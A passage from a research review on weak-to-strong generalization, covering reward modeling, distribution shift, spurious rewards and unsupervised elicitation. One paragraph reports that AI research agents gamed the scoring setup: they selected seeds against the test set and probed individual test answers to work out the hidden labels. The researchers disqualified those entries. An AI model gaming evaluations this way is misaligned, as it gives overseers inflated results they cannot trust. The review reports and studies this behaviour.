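| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases and about equal in the fourth. According to the paper, this suggests that weak-to-strong generalization emerges once pretraining has made the relevant concepts separable by a linear classifier.

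The experiment's design makes some correlation almost inevitable. The researchers froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear layer on its features, so the student was itself a linear classifier. It differed from the probe mainly in learning from weak labels instead of correct ones, so features that help one should usually help the other. Both accuracies also rise early in pretraining, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

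Because the network was frozen, training on any set of labels also could not have added features that were missing at the early checkpoints. The study therefore measures when pretraining produces usable features, but does not test whether weak labels could have created them if the network's weights had been updated.

Such a test would start from the same early checkpoints but train the whole network. It would train a student on larger and larger sets of weak labels and compare it with a model trained on correct labels. If both models failed, the problem would be learning the task at all, as in the failure lemma. If only the student failed, the weak labels would be the likely cause. Results on reward modeling would be hard to interpret, since even fully pretrained students often gain little on it.

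## Why are the results on reward modeling poor?

A missing skill probably explains only part of the poor results on reward modeling. In later work on public data, some students recovered nearly the whole gap without being given any ground-truth labels, which suggests they already had most of the skill the task required. The first and best-known results came from private ChatGPT data, and nobody has established why they were poor.

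### Predicting which reply a person prefers

Each example in reward modeling consists of a prompt and two replies, with a record of which reply a person preferred. The model scores each reply separately. The difference between the scores gives the predicted probability that the person prefers the first one:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

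Burns and colleagues usually found a PGR of about 0.1 with naive finetuning on the ChatGPT data. It almost never exceeded 0.2, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Bootstrapping had helped in chess but gave no improvement here, because small steps between models did not recover a larger share of the gap than big steps.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. Stopping training at peak accuracy, which can only be identified with correct labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points.

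Extra training on the replies helped more. Before using the weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of all the replies in the dataset, without indicating which ones people had preferred. This step, called generative finetuning, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Together with ideal early stopping, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, close to the results of naive finetuning on language benchmarks and chess.

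### Results on public preference data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports similar experiments on three public helpfulness datasets and three public harmlessness datasets. A 1B-parameter Llama model supervised an 8B one, and a 1.7B Qwen3 model supervised an 8B one. The table gives the results for naive finetuning, averaged over three runs and tested on new pairs from the same dataset. "Gap" is the ceiling's lead over the supervisor, and "gain" is the student's lead over the supervisor, both in percentage points.

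| Dataset | Llama gap | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen3 gap | Qwen3 gain | Qwen3 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 3.5 | −3.1 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.23 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.46 | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 10 |
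| RAIL | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −0.19 |

The PGRs vary so much mainly because the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are small. The PGR of about 10 comes from a student that scored 0.8 points above its supervisor when the ceiling was less than 0.1 points above it. The HelpSteer3 test set has 915 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at 75% accuracy. Comparisons between models on the same pairs are somewhat more precise, but several of the Qwen3 gaps are still too small to measure reliably.

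Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives a steadier PGR: 0.84 for Llama, −0.16 for Qwen3 and 0.54 overall. The Llama students did far better than those in the ChatGPT experiment, while the Qwen3 students were on average slightly worse than their supervisors.

The Llama students also had an easier task. They had only eight times as many parameters as their supervisors, whereas Burns and colleagues also tested much larger gaps. Both Llama models were "Instruct" versions, which the developer had already trained to give replies that people prefer, while Burns and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained.

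Other public datasets can be too easy to be informative. Yao and colleagues used CAI-Harmless, where the model must pick the more harmless of two replies. After training on correct labels, a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters reached 92.5% accuracy, and the smallest GPT-2 model reached 91.0%. When students trained for more epochs on these models' labels, their accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, and the largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that reversed versions of the standard losses gave better students in most settings on this dataset and a set of helpfulness preferences.

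*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports a low PGR on public data with a student that had only been pretrained. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on preferences from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Their test included pairs from two other benchmarks, so it was harder than one drawn only from the training datasets.

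"Poor" is therefore still a fair description of simple methods when the student has only been pretrained and the supervisor is much weaker. It does not fit the Llama results, and most of the Qwen3 gaps are too small to draw a conclusion from.

### Four possible explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's errors are easy to copy | Accuracy peaks early, and stopping at the peak recovers much of the loss |
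| Human labels are noisy, so the ceiling is low | Gaps are small and PGR varies erratically |
| The student represents the preference concept only weakly | Improving its features helps, and its own judgement of replies is unreliable |
| A preference combines many criteria | Correct labels from one group of raters are a poor guide to another group's preferences |

### Copying the supervisor

The early fall in accuracy shows that students on the ChatGPT data did copy their supervisors' mistakes. But ideal early stopping raised PGR by only 5 percentage points on this data, compared with 15 on the language tasks, where results were much better. If copying late in training were the main reason for the difference in results, early stopping should have helped more on reward modeling than on the language tasks.

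Results from early stopping may underestimate the damage, since stopping early cannot help with mistakes that the student learns at the same time as the correct answers. On HelpSteer3, Le and colleagues found that stopping based on validation results raised the Llama student's gain from 1.7 to 2.5 points, for a PGR of 0.47. With the same approach, the Qwen3 student still performed worse than its supervisor.

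The confidence loss, which had greatly reduced copying on language benchmarks, also did not help these students. Across the twelve combinations, they averaged 1.6 points below the ceiling with the confidence loss and 1.0 points below with naive finetuning. Rewarding a student for being confident in its own answers helps only if those answers are usually better than the supervisor's, and on preference data they may not be.

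*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examined cases in which the student is confidently wrong about examples that the supervisor handles badly. It tested four training methods on two preference datasets. The similarity between the student's errors and the supervisor's only weakly predicted these failures, and variance in the student's own predictions was a better predictor. Copying the supervisor's errors contributes to poor results, but it does not seem to be the only cause.

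### Noisy human labels

People often disagree about which reply is better, so even an excellent reward model will contradict many of the recorded preferences. Random errors in the test labels lower the ceiling, but they do not lower PGR. If a share *n* of the test labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = *n* + (1 − 2*n*) × true accuracy

Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%. With 20% of the test labels wrong, their measured accuracies are 56%, 65% and 74%. PGR is 0.5 in both cases, because the label errors shrink the student's gain and the gap between supervisor and ceiling by the same factor.

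The smaller gap makes PGR less precise, which fits the erratic values in the public data but not the consistently low ChatGPT results. Errors in the training labels have a less predictable effect, because they can make both the supervisor and the ceiling worse.

Human labels contain mistakes that a model can avoid. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that finetunes a model on its own labels, without outside supervision. On a reward modeling task built from the Alpaca dataset, this method beat training on crowdsourced human labels and matched training on the reference labels. The model must therefore have been able to distinguish better replies from worse ones before it was trained on any preference labels.

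### What does generative finetuning add?

The improvement from generative finetuning suggests that the student's features were part of the problem on the ChatGPT data. Training the student to predict the text of many chatbot replies could make the differences between good and bad replies more prominent in its features, which would make those differences easier to learn from weak labels.

But Burns and colleagues warn that some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so a student that learns to predict them may pick up new knowledge, even without seeing which ones people preferred. They compare this with pretraining leakage and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models. Without that test, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from eliciting an existing skill, teaching a new one, or both.

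The way PGR works complicates the comparison further. Burns and colleagues gave the strong ceiling the same extra training as the student, but not the weak supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 0.1. If generative finetuning adds two points to both the student and the ceiling, PGR becomes

(63 − 60) / (72 − 60) = 0.25

The student is still nine points below the ceiling, so the weak labels are no more effective than before at closing that gap. Part of the reported improvement may therefore come from better models in general.

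Le and colleagues provide separate evidence that features matter. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before finetuning and penalises the student when its features for a reply move too far from the copy's. This eliminated the average 1.0-point shortfall from the ceiling. They also trained linear probes to predict the correct HelpSteer3 preferences from the Llama students' features, and the probes were 4.1 points more accurate with ANCHOR than with naive finetuning.

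The strong models therefore had useful features before they saw any weak labels, and naive finetuning made worse use of them. The Llama student had already gone through its developer's preference training, so its features may not have come from pretraining alone.

### Many criteria in one preference

A person comparing two replies may consider qualities such as accuracy, completeness, tone, length and safety, but the label records only which reply they preferred. Even a student that can judge each quality still has to learn how the raters weigh them.

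Suppose raters always choose the more accurate reply, and in 600 of 1,000 pairs it is also the better written one. A supervisor that can judge only the writing labels those 600 pairs correctly and the other 400 incorrectly. A student that can judge both fits these labels best by following the writing, which matches all of them, while accuracy matches only 60%. It then scores 60%, the same as its supervisor, for a PGR of 0. The student has every skill the task requires, but training on these labels teaches it to judge the writing instead of the accuracy.

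Raters also differ in what they value. Le and colleagues trained a strong Llama model on correct HelpSteer3 labels, and it scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 but only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. When they trained the same model on Anthropic Helpful's own labels, it scored 72.6% there. Both datasets are about helpfulness, but they differ in their prompts, replies and labelling methods. Anthropic Helpful records a choice between two replies, while HelpSteer3 has several annotators grade how strongly they prefer one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from these differences and how much from the raters' values.

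*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained linear scoring layers on the same frozen Llama features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Since the features were identical, they could not explain the differences in accuracy, which had to come from the training data. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons.

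Reward models also struggle to identify the reply that fits a particular preference, as opposed to one that is generally good. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 leading reward models on 1,097 examples covering diverse preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The best model picked the right reply from several candidates only 49.27% of the time. These models had not learned from weak supervisors in the sense used here, so part of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

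If a ceiling model learns the priorities of a particular group of raters from correct labels, some of its lead over the supervisor comes from information about those raters. Pretraining could not have supplied all of this information. The supervisor also trains on the raters' labels, so it can pass on some of their priorities, but only for the qualities it can detect.

### Methods found by AI agents

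After the two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23, Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Over five days and 800 combined hours of work, they raised PGR to 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, gets much of its information from the student itself. It first searches the student's features, without using labels, for a direction that separates the two replies and reverses when they swap places. The supervisor's labels then show which end of the direction means "preferred". Next, the method trains the student briefly, giving most weight to examples on which the direction and the supervisor agree. It then adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and reverse when the replies swap places. The final prediction combines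 16 students trained this way.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before training. It asks the strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both possible orders, and estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.7, while the supervisor prefers reply B and is right about 60% of such pairs. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives

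probability of A = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The corrected label therefore favours A. If the strong model had given A a probability of only 0.52, the result would be 0.42 and the label would still favour B. After training the student on the corrected labels, the method uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again.

Some of the agents' methods are much simpler. One reached a PGR of 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the weak labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them with a lower learning rate. The human researchers had also tuned a method that trains on confident labels, yet none of their methods exceeded 0.23, so such a large improvement from a small change calls for some caution.

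The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test set. Some agents exploited this deliberately. One trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed their answers to individual test examples and worked out the correct labels from the change in PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. Even so, the method that scored 0.97 would probably score lower on fresh data.

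Tests on other tasks partly address this concern. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging whether solutions to math and coding problems were correct, adjusting the training settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the results on coding worse.

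Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to how heavily the second method relies on the strong model's judgement before training. That judgement was much weaker on coding than on math, and a method that elicits existing skills should fail in this way when those skills are weak.

The gains did not carry over to a much larger model. Using a set of helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's production training system, the label-correction method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which could be due to chance. The model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example with a probability of 0.52.

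Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit the model's preferences well. They asked it to name the better reply in a single token, without letting it reason first. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* lends some support to this view. In that work, researchers used a reward model produced without human labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The two projects used different data and measured different things, but together they make it unlikely that the results were poor because the model knew nothing about people's preferences.

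### How much of the shortfall is a missing skill?

A missing skill probably explains little of the original shortfall for the small Qwen models that the agents worked with. The earlier methods recovered only 23% of the gap (a PGR of 0.23), and better methods closed most of the rest with the same supervisor, so the student had some relevant competence that the earlier methods did not use. Even if the highest scores are inflated, the strong results on math suggest that the agents found more than quirks of one test set.

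The answer is much less definite for the ChatGPT results. Naive finetuning left about 90% of the gap unrecovered. Generative finetuning with ideal early stopping still left 60% to 70%, and nobody has shown how much of that comes from missing skills, missing knowledge of the raters' priorities or poor elicitation. A missing skill could also explain part of the gap that generative finetuning closed, if the finetuning taught the students something new.

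Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling did so much worse than the language benchmarks. One possibility is that the benchmarks were unusually favourable. Wen and colleagues built preference, math and coding tests that a model could not solve by recalling its pretraining data. Most of their baseline methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2, and reward modeling no longer stood out as the difficult case. Their models and tests differ too much from the 2023 ones to settle the question, but the results suggest that researchers may have expected too much of other tasks because the benchmark questions were familiar to the models.

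Part of the difference may also remain no matter how much a model learns in pretraining. A science question has the same answer for everyone, but the preferred reply depends on who is judging. Even a student model with every relevant skill would need reliable labels from the judges, or a clear account of what they value, to predict their choices.

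## What happens on newly invented tasks and shifted data?

Nobody appears to have published a weak-to-strong experiment in which a language model learns a task invented after its training data was complete. This would be the cleanest test of whether weak labels can teach a missing skill, because pretraining could not have covered the task. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from supervisors that label unfamiliar data, and from training methods whose feedback contains little or no information about the right answer. Most of it suggests that the models improved by using abilities they already had.

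### How to build an invented task

Suppose researchers make up a language, ask models whether a sentence follows its grammar, and compare the supervisor, student and ceiling as usual. If the student beats its supervisor, it cannot have done so by remembering the answers.

This result could still have several explanations, so the experiment needs two more students. One has the same architecture but starts from random weights. If it gains as much as the pretrained student, pretraining was not the cause. The other trains on labels that have the same error rate but whose errors are random, which shows how much of the gain could come from averaging.

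Researchers have already built languages that would suit such a test. *Rashid* (2026) turns real languages into "new" ones by consistently swapping each character for another and giving the result an invented name. The researchers can reverse the swap to check a model's answers, but the models they tested could not, even with step-by-step instructions. The models learn these languages from material in the prompt, with no weak supervisor.

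A model can recognize a disguised language by its special characters. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) reports that 87% of its Latin-script languages have a unique set of these characters. When the researchers only shuffled characters within each language's own alphabet, the model Qwen3.6 still named three to nine languages per run and cited the accents as evidence. They therefore replaced the special characters altogether, mapping vowels to vowels and consonants to consonants so that the text still looked like a natural language.

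An invented task keeps the answers out of the pretraining data, but not the underlying skills and structure. Polish keeps its grammar even when a cipher disguises it perfectly, so a model that knows related languages has an advantage. Similarly, in the tests with invented facts, the models had probably practised joining two facts during pretraining.

Removing the ingredients too would eventually make the task pointless. If the researchers labeled every sentence yes or no by coin flip, pretraining could not help, but the correct labels would also contain no rule that the strong model could apply to new sentences. A useful test needs a rule that the strong model can learn from correct labels but cannot work out from what it already knows.

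### When the data shift but the skill does not

A distribution shift is a change in the kind of input a model sees, and the correct rule can stay the same. Suppose a supervisor trained on film reviews has to label reviews of kitchen appliances. It has learned that "unpredictable" is praise, which is often true of a plot but not of an oven. Its labels therefore get worse, even though the strong student may have seen thousands of appliance reviews in pretraining and be able to interpret them well.

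*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that naive finetuning fails under such shifts, often leaving the student less accurate than its supervisors. This can happen even when the student has the needed skills, because a shift can concentrate the supervisor's errors on a recognisable group of inputs, such as reviews that contain "unpredictable", and students easily copy such errors.

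The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how to combine them at the same time as it trains the student. Suppose three supervisors give an appliance review probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 of being positive. With equal weights the average is 0.47, so the label is negative. If training has moved the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the result is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64

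and the label becomes positive. This helps if the supervisor with the largest weight is the one that copes best with the new data. In the experiments, RAVEN did give more weight to the more accurate supervisors.

The tests covered image classification, text classification and preference alignment. RAVEN outperformed the alternative methods by over 30% on shifted data and matched or beat existing methods on data that had not shifted. The 30% compares RAVEN with other ways of training the student, not with the supervisors, so it is not a PGR. Where naive finetuning makes a student perform worse than its supervisors, a method can gain a lot just by avoiding that damage. Weighting supervisors also depends on at least one of them being fairly reliable on the new inputs, and none will be if they all lack the skill.

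Researchers could distinguish a shift in the data from a missing skill by counting how many correct labels from the new data the strong model needs to do well. Eliciting a skill the model already has usually takes far fewer labels than teaching it a new one. The chess models that trained on easy puzzles and failed to improve on the hardest ones faced a shift in difficulty, and counting labels could have shown whether they also lacked the skill.

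### Rewards that carry no information

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extensive mathematical pretraining, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues also tried several other rewards, with these results:

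| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

The same treatment often did nothing for models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, state this formally. If each reward is an independent coin flip, then

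information(reward; correctness | problem, training so far) = 0

The training does not depend on the answer key, so any reliable gain must come from the model's existing knowledge and abilities, together with whatever it can use in the problems and instructions. A network with random weights would produce gibberish, and rewarding some of that gibberish would not teach it mathematics.

It is less clear why the changes should favour correct answers at all. The usual training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

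advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With coin flips, positive and negative advantages are equally common and average to zero.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far training can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 1. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and random rewards raised the frequency of this from 65% to over 90%.

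### Were the answers memorised?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer the simpler explanation that Qwen was trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% of them, despite the missing text. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newly released set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%, about the same as Llama's.

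To rule out memory, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of these. The resulting dataset is called RandomCalculation. They trained Qwen on 700 expressions with either five or ten steps and tested it on another 300. The answers are often long decimals, which the model rarely gets exactly right, so the correct reward gives partial credit:

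reward = 1 − ½ × min(error, 1) − ½ × min(error / size of correct answer, 1)

If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45.

With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable. It produced small gains on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format, but these faded on the ten-step problems. Reversing the correct reward made performance collapse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best of 16 attempts even with the correct reward, and random or wrong rewards left it worse than before.

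Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Their evidence that Qwen memorized those problems is strong. The comparison with RandomCalculation is less conclusive, because its problems are new but also require long, exact calculations instead of mathematical insight. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for them.

Format also explains part of the original gain. The untrained Qwen model did much worse on problems in the standard chat format than on the same problems presented plainly. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement from training only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the chat format.

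Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the contamination accounts. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model already further trained on a stronger reasoning model's output improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although training without clipping later broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much.

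They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, the average loss of useful training signal is

*n* × (*G* − *n*) / *G*

For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are. But the formula also gives the full signal that correct rewards would have provided. The average push towards correct answers is therefore zero for both strong and weak models. This helps explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it should rise.

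The Llama result does not rule out contamination either. Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama model and the model that taught it show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### The same model at different stages of training

Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid memorised answers. They also tested saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training. They trained each copy for 500 steps of reinforcement learning, with either correct or random rewards.

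An early copy, which had seen 34 billion tokens of text, gained less than one percentage point with either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards. Random rewards added 4.3 points. The developers then continued training on a smaller collection of high-quality and task-focused text. A copy from shortly after this change started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

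That last figure depends on four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains without memorised answers, but not reliably. The task-focused text may also have included very similar problems, though it could not have included the same ones.

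In another experiment, two copies of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from later in training, trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had written them, the later copy gained 4.5 and the earlier copy gained 0.6. Since both trained on the same material, the difference in gains must come from the models themselves. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on how many sampled answers are correct.

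Accuracy improved even when the training questions were meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Accuracy on genuine problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so training must have changed how it used the arithmetic it already knew. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably.

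The early copy is the most relevant to the question of missing skills. Even correct rewards barely improved it, probably because it hardly ever wrote a correct answer to reward. Two copies that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards, so accuracy before training did not show how much each could improve. The amount of pretraining the model needed before correct rewards helped much also varied by task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards could raise the model to 97.5% on questions that required it to look up and combine invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic.

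*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Which cause is correct matters less for weak-to-strong generalization, because memorised solutions, a habit of reasoning in code and unused arithmetic ability all come from earlier training.

### How rewards differ from weak labels

A reward only rates answers that the model itself has written, so if the model never writes a correct one, training has nothing to reinforce. A weak label supplies an answer, so it could teach the model something the model would never have produced.

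Weak labels also contain information about the task. If a supervisor answers balanced yes/no questions with 70% accuracy and its errors are random, each label provides about 0.12 bits of information about the correct answer:

1 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12

A thousand such labels provide about 120 bits of information about the correct answers, while a thousand coin flips provide none. A gain from random rewards is therefore strong evidence that the model already had the skill, whereas a gain from weak labels could come from existing skill, new learning or both.

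Weak-to-strong experiments could use the same kind of control by training an extra copy of the strong model on labels shuffled at random between inputs. Any improvement in this copy would have to come from learning the format or from skills it already had, so only the additional gain from the real weak labels could reflect their content. In the chess experiments where every model started at 0.0%, training one student on random legal moves would have shown how much of the improvement came from learning to write a valid move.

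### A preference the model could not guess

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* goes further and removes the supervisor. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds consistent. Each possible set receives a score:

score = *α* × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

Here *α* balances the two parts. The first part is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as whether a solution is correct. The second rules out contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. The search usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then adds or revises one label at a time, normally keeping changes that raise the score.

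Models finetuned on these labels did almost as well as models finetuned on correct ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging maths solutions, 90.9% against 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions, and 79.7% against 80.5% at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, which shows that a model can bring out a skill that people would supervise poorly.

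ICM's labels produced substantially better results as examples in a prompt than label sets with the same accuracy but random errors, so accuracy alone does not explain why they worked. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* suggests that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this idea, in which the pretrained model determines which sets of labels count as simple and therefore likely.

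To find the method's limits, the researchers invented a preference for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", and they counted that one as better. The instructions were only to choose the better poem. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than chance.

This control shows that consistency alone cannot reveal an arbitrary preference. It also makes the successes more credible, because a method with access to the correct labels should have succeeded here too. But the model already had the skill this task required, since any large language model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun". It lacked only the information that this was what the researchers wanted.

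Even poor labels could have supplied that information, as long as their errors were random. If the labels were 70% accurate, the sun rule would match about 70 out of 100 of them, while an unrelated rule would match about 50. A student that identified the sun rule this way could have a PGR close to 1, and this would still be elicitation.

| | The model can already detect the property | The model cannot yet detect it |
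|---|---|---|
| **The model can tell what is wanted** | Familiar benchmarks | Known tasks beyond its ability |
| **The model cannot tell what is wanted** | Poems about the sun | A newly invented rule that needs a new skill |

Models can also label the wrong property. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that train only on easy examples. When prompted to judge whether political statements were factually correct, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When prompted to label online comments for sexual explicitness, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Weak labels could help by steering the student away from the more prominent property, provided the supervisor had not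 made the same mistake.

None of these experiments covers the bottom-right cell of the table. The poem test could cover it if the word "sun" were replaced with a property the model cannot yet recognise, such as a newly invented, complicated metre. A small model trained on correct examples would then label the poems for a larger one. If the larger model outperformed the small one, and a copy of the larger model trained on shuffled labels did not, the weak labels would have done more than elicit an existing skill.
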